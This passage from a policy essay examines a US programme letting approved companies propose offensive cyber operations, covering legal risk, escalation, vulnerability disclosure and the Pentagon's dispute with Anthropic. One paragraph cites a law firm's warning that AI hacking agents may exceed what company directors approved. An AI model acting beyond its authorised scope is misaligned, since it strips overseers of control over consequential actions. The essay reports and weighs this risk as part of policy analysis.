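Cooper and Chertoff (2026) argue in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that this is closer to ordinary defence contracting than to permission for victims to "hack back" at their attackers, as some coverage described it. The text supports them. A hacked bank gains no right to strike, but it may pass what it knows to an approved company, which can then propose an operation to the government.

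The memorandum excludes only groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, and it directs officials to assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A Russian gang that steals for itself most of the year and does occasional favours for Russian intelligence would be a legitimate target. CSIS's analysts overstated the limit when they wrote that the memorandum forbids going after groups associated with a state.

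Companies may not want the work. American law makes it a crime to enter a computer without permission, with an exception for authorised police and intelligence activity. Cooper and Chertoff point out that no court has decided whether the exception covers a contractor, and foreign governments have no reason to respect it. Leonard Bailey of the Institute for Security and Technology expects executives at the companies large enough to make a difference to refuse such poorly defined risks (Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*). Companies have also told CSIS analysts that they fear revenge on their employees, particularly by drug cartels. CSIS wants Congress to protect participants from lawsuits for an initial year and then reconsider.

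The government's operating procedures were due on 11 October. Four days later, officials were still laying the groundwork and had not settled how to pay companies or protect them, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*.

### Escalation and mistaken identity

Stuxnet is the best example of an offensive operation that may have provoked attacks on Americans. The program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium. Between 2011 and 2013, Iranian hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, though the banks had no part in the decision to use Stuxnet. American officials widely saw the attacks as retaliation for Stuxnet and for sanctions.

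Actions against criminals could have a similar effect if a government backs the criminals. The law firm Steptoe warns in *Private Sector Hackers* that poorly controlled operations could lead hostile states to step up the campaigns they run with criminals. The presumption that criminal groups are independent of governments makes this more likely, since an American company could attack part of a foreign intelligence operation while believing it was fighting thieves.

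Supporters reply that restraint has not protected anyone. China established hidden access to American utilities without provocation, and the memorandum rules out the operations most likely to start a war. This argument is persuasive for espionage and crime, where adversaries are already doing as much as they can, but weaker for sabotage, where other states still seem to be holding back.

Attackers also route their traffic through other people's machines. A bank that traced Volt Typhoon's traffic in 2023 would have found a router in a small American office, and destroying it would have harmed another victim. Agencies can reduce such mistakes by investigating for longer, but CSIS notes that separating state hackers from criminals can take months, by which time the chance to act may have passed. Its analysts suggest that the government list permitted targets in advance so that companies could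 act quickly against groups that investigators already understand.

AI agents add another way to hit the wrong target. The law firm Crowell warns in *License to Hack* that agents are more likely to go beyond what the directors approved, which could cost the company its deposit within minutes. Forbidding agents would avoid this risk but leave human teams trying to shut down servers that the other side's agents can rebuild in hours.

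### Tools that escape and flaws kept secret

Unlike a missile, which is destroyed when used, a hacking tool leaves a copy on the target's computer for anyone who finds it. Thieves can also take tools before their owners use them. According to The Washington Post, the NSA used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning of a theft. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, hackers whom the American government linked to North Korea used it in WannaCry, ransomware that infected more than 200,000 computers and forced British hospitals to turn patients away.

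The NSA had faced a choice that comes with every such discovery. Americans and their adversaries usually use the same software, such as Windows. If the agency reports a flaw, the supplier can protect Americans, but the agency loses a way into foreign networks. If it keeps the flaw secret, it can go on spying, but Americans stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. American agencies weigh these interests in a formal review, and in 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through that review. The percentage does not show how dangerous the other flaws were.

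The argument for secrecy depends on how soon somebody else would find the same flaw. In 2017 researchers at RAND studied a collection of secret flaws and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7 percent of them each year. At that rate, the chance that an outsider finds a given flaw within two years is about 11 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.057)² ≈ 0.11

If AI models raised the yearly rediscovery rate to 50 percent, a hypothetical figure, the chance would be 75 percent. Other people fixed some flaws before Anthropic could report them, which suggests that rediscovery is becoming more common but does not establish the new rate.

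AI also reduces what an agency loses by reporting a software flaw. When a good flaw took an expert months to find, giving it up was a serious loss. An agency whose models find several a week can report most of them and still have others, and it can often use published flaws against foreign organisations that are slow to install updates. The main objection is that rivals will not do the same. Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws to its government within 48 hours, which gives its hackers an early look. But an American agency that keeps a flaw secret does not stop China from using it, and leaves American computers exposed.

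### Who would do the work

Offence and defence compete for the same people, because finding a network's weaknesses takes much the same skill whether the aim is to exploit them or fix them. *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, a paper from the British research institute BISI, predicts that the strategy will energise offensive planning while the loss of CISA's staff weakens basic defences. CISA is trying to refill 600 jobs, which would be harder if a new industry of private hackers offered better pay.

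CSIS's analysts answer that much of the talent already works in companies, outside the government's reach, and that small firms have struggled to win offensive contracts. A programme that hires these companies would add people to the national effort instead of taking them from CISA. That is probably true of specialists who write attack tools and don't want to advise a rural water board, but less true of the security firms that utilities hire to keep intruders out, because those firms have to choose which customers get their best staff.

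### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government also depends on companies for the AI itself. In 2024, the Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

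On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and forbade other contractors to use Anthropic as a subcontractor. It also required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argued that the department was contradicting itself by demanding more of a product it had called dangerous. The six-month limit gives a rough idea of how long the military thought it would need to replace one supplier's model.

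Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, a federal judge set one designation aside on 27 August, after describing the government's supporting record as "slim". In Washington, the federal appeals court upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was the defence secretary's responsibility, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed about whether Anthropic fitted the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

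After the Pentagon lost in California, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made its case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do. The worry is reasonable, since an AI company, unlike a rifle maker, can change its product after the sale. But neither of Anthropic's limits concerned hacking foreign networks, and the Pentagon could have bought another company's model without labelling Anthropic a security risk.

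The ban hurts both offence and defence. Chinese state hackers used Claude in 2025 by lying about who they were, while the American military is choosing to give up one of the strongest hacking models. Using several suppliers would make the military less dependent on any one, but other suppliers may face pressure to set limits similar to Anthropic's. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.
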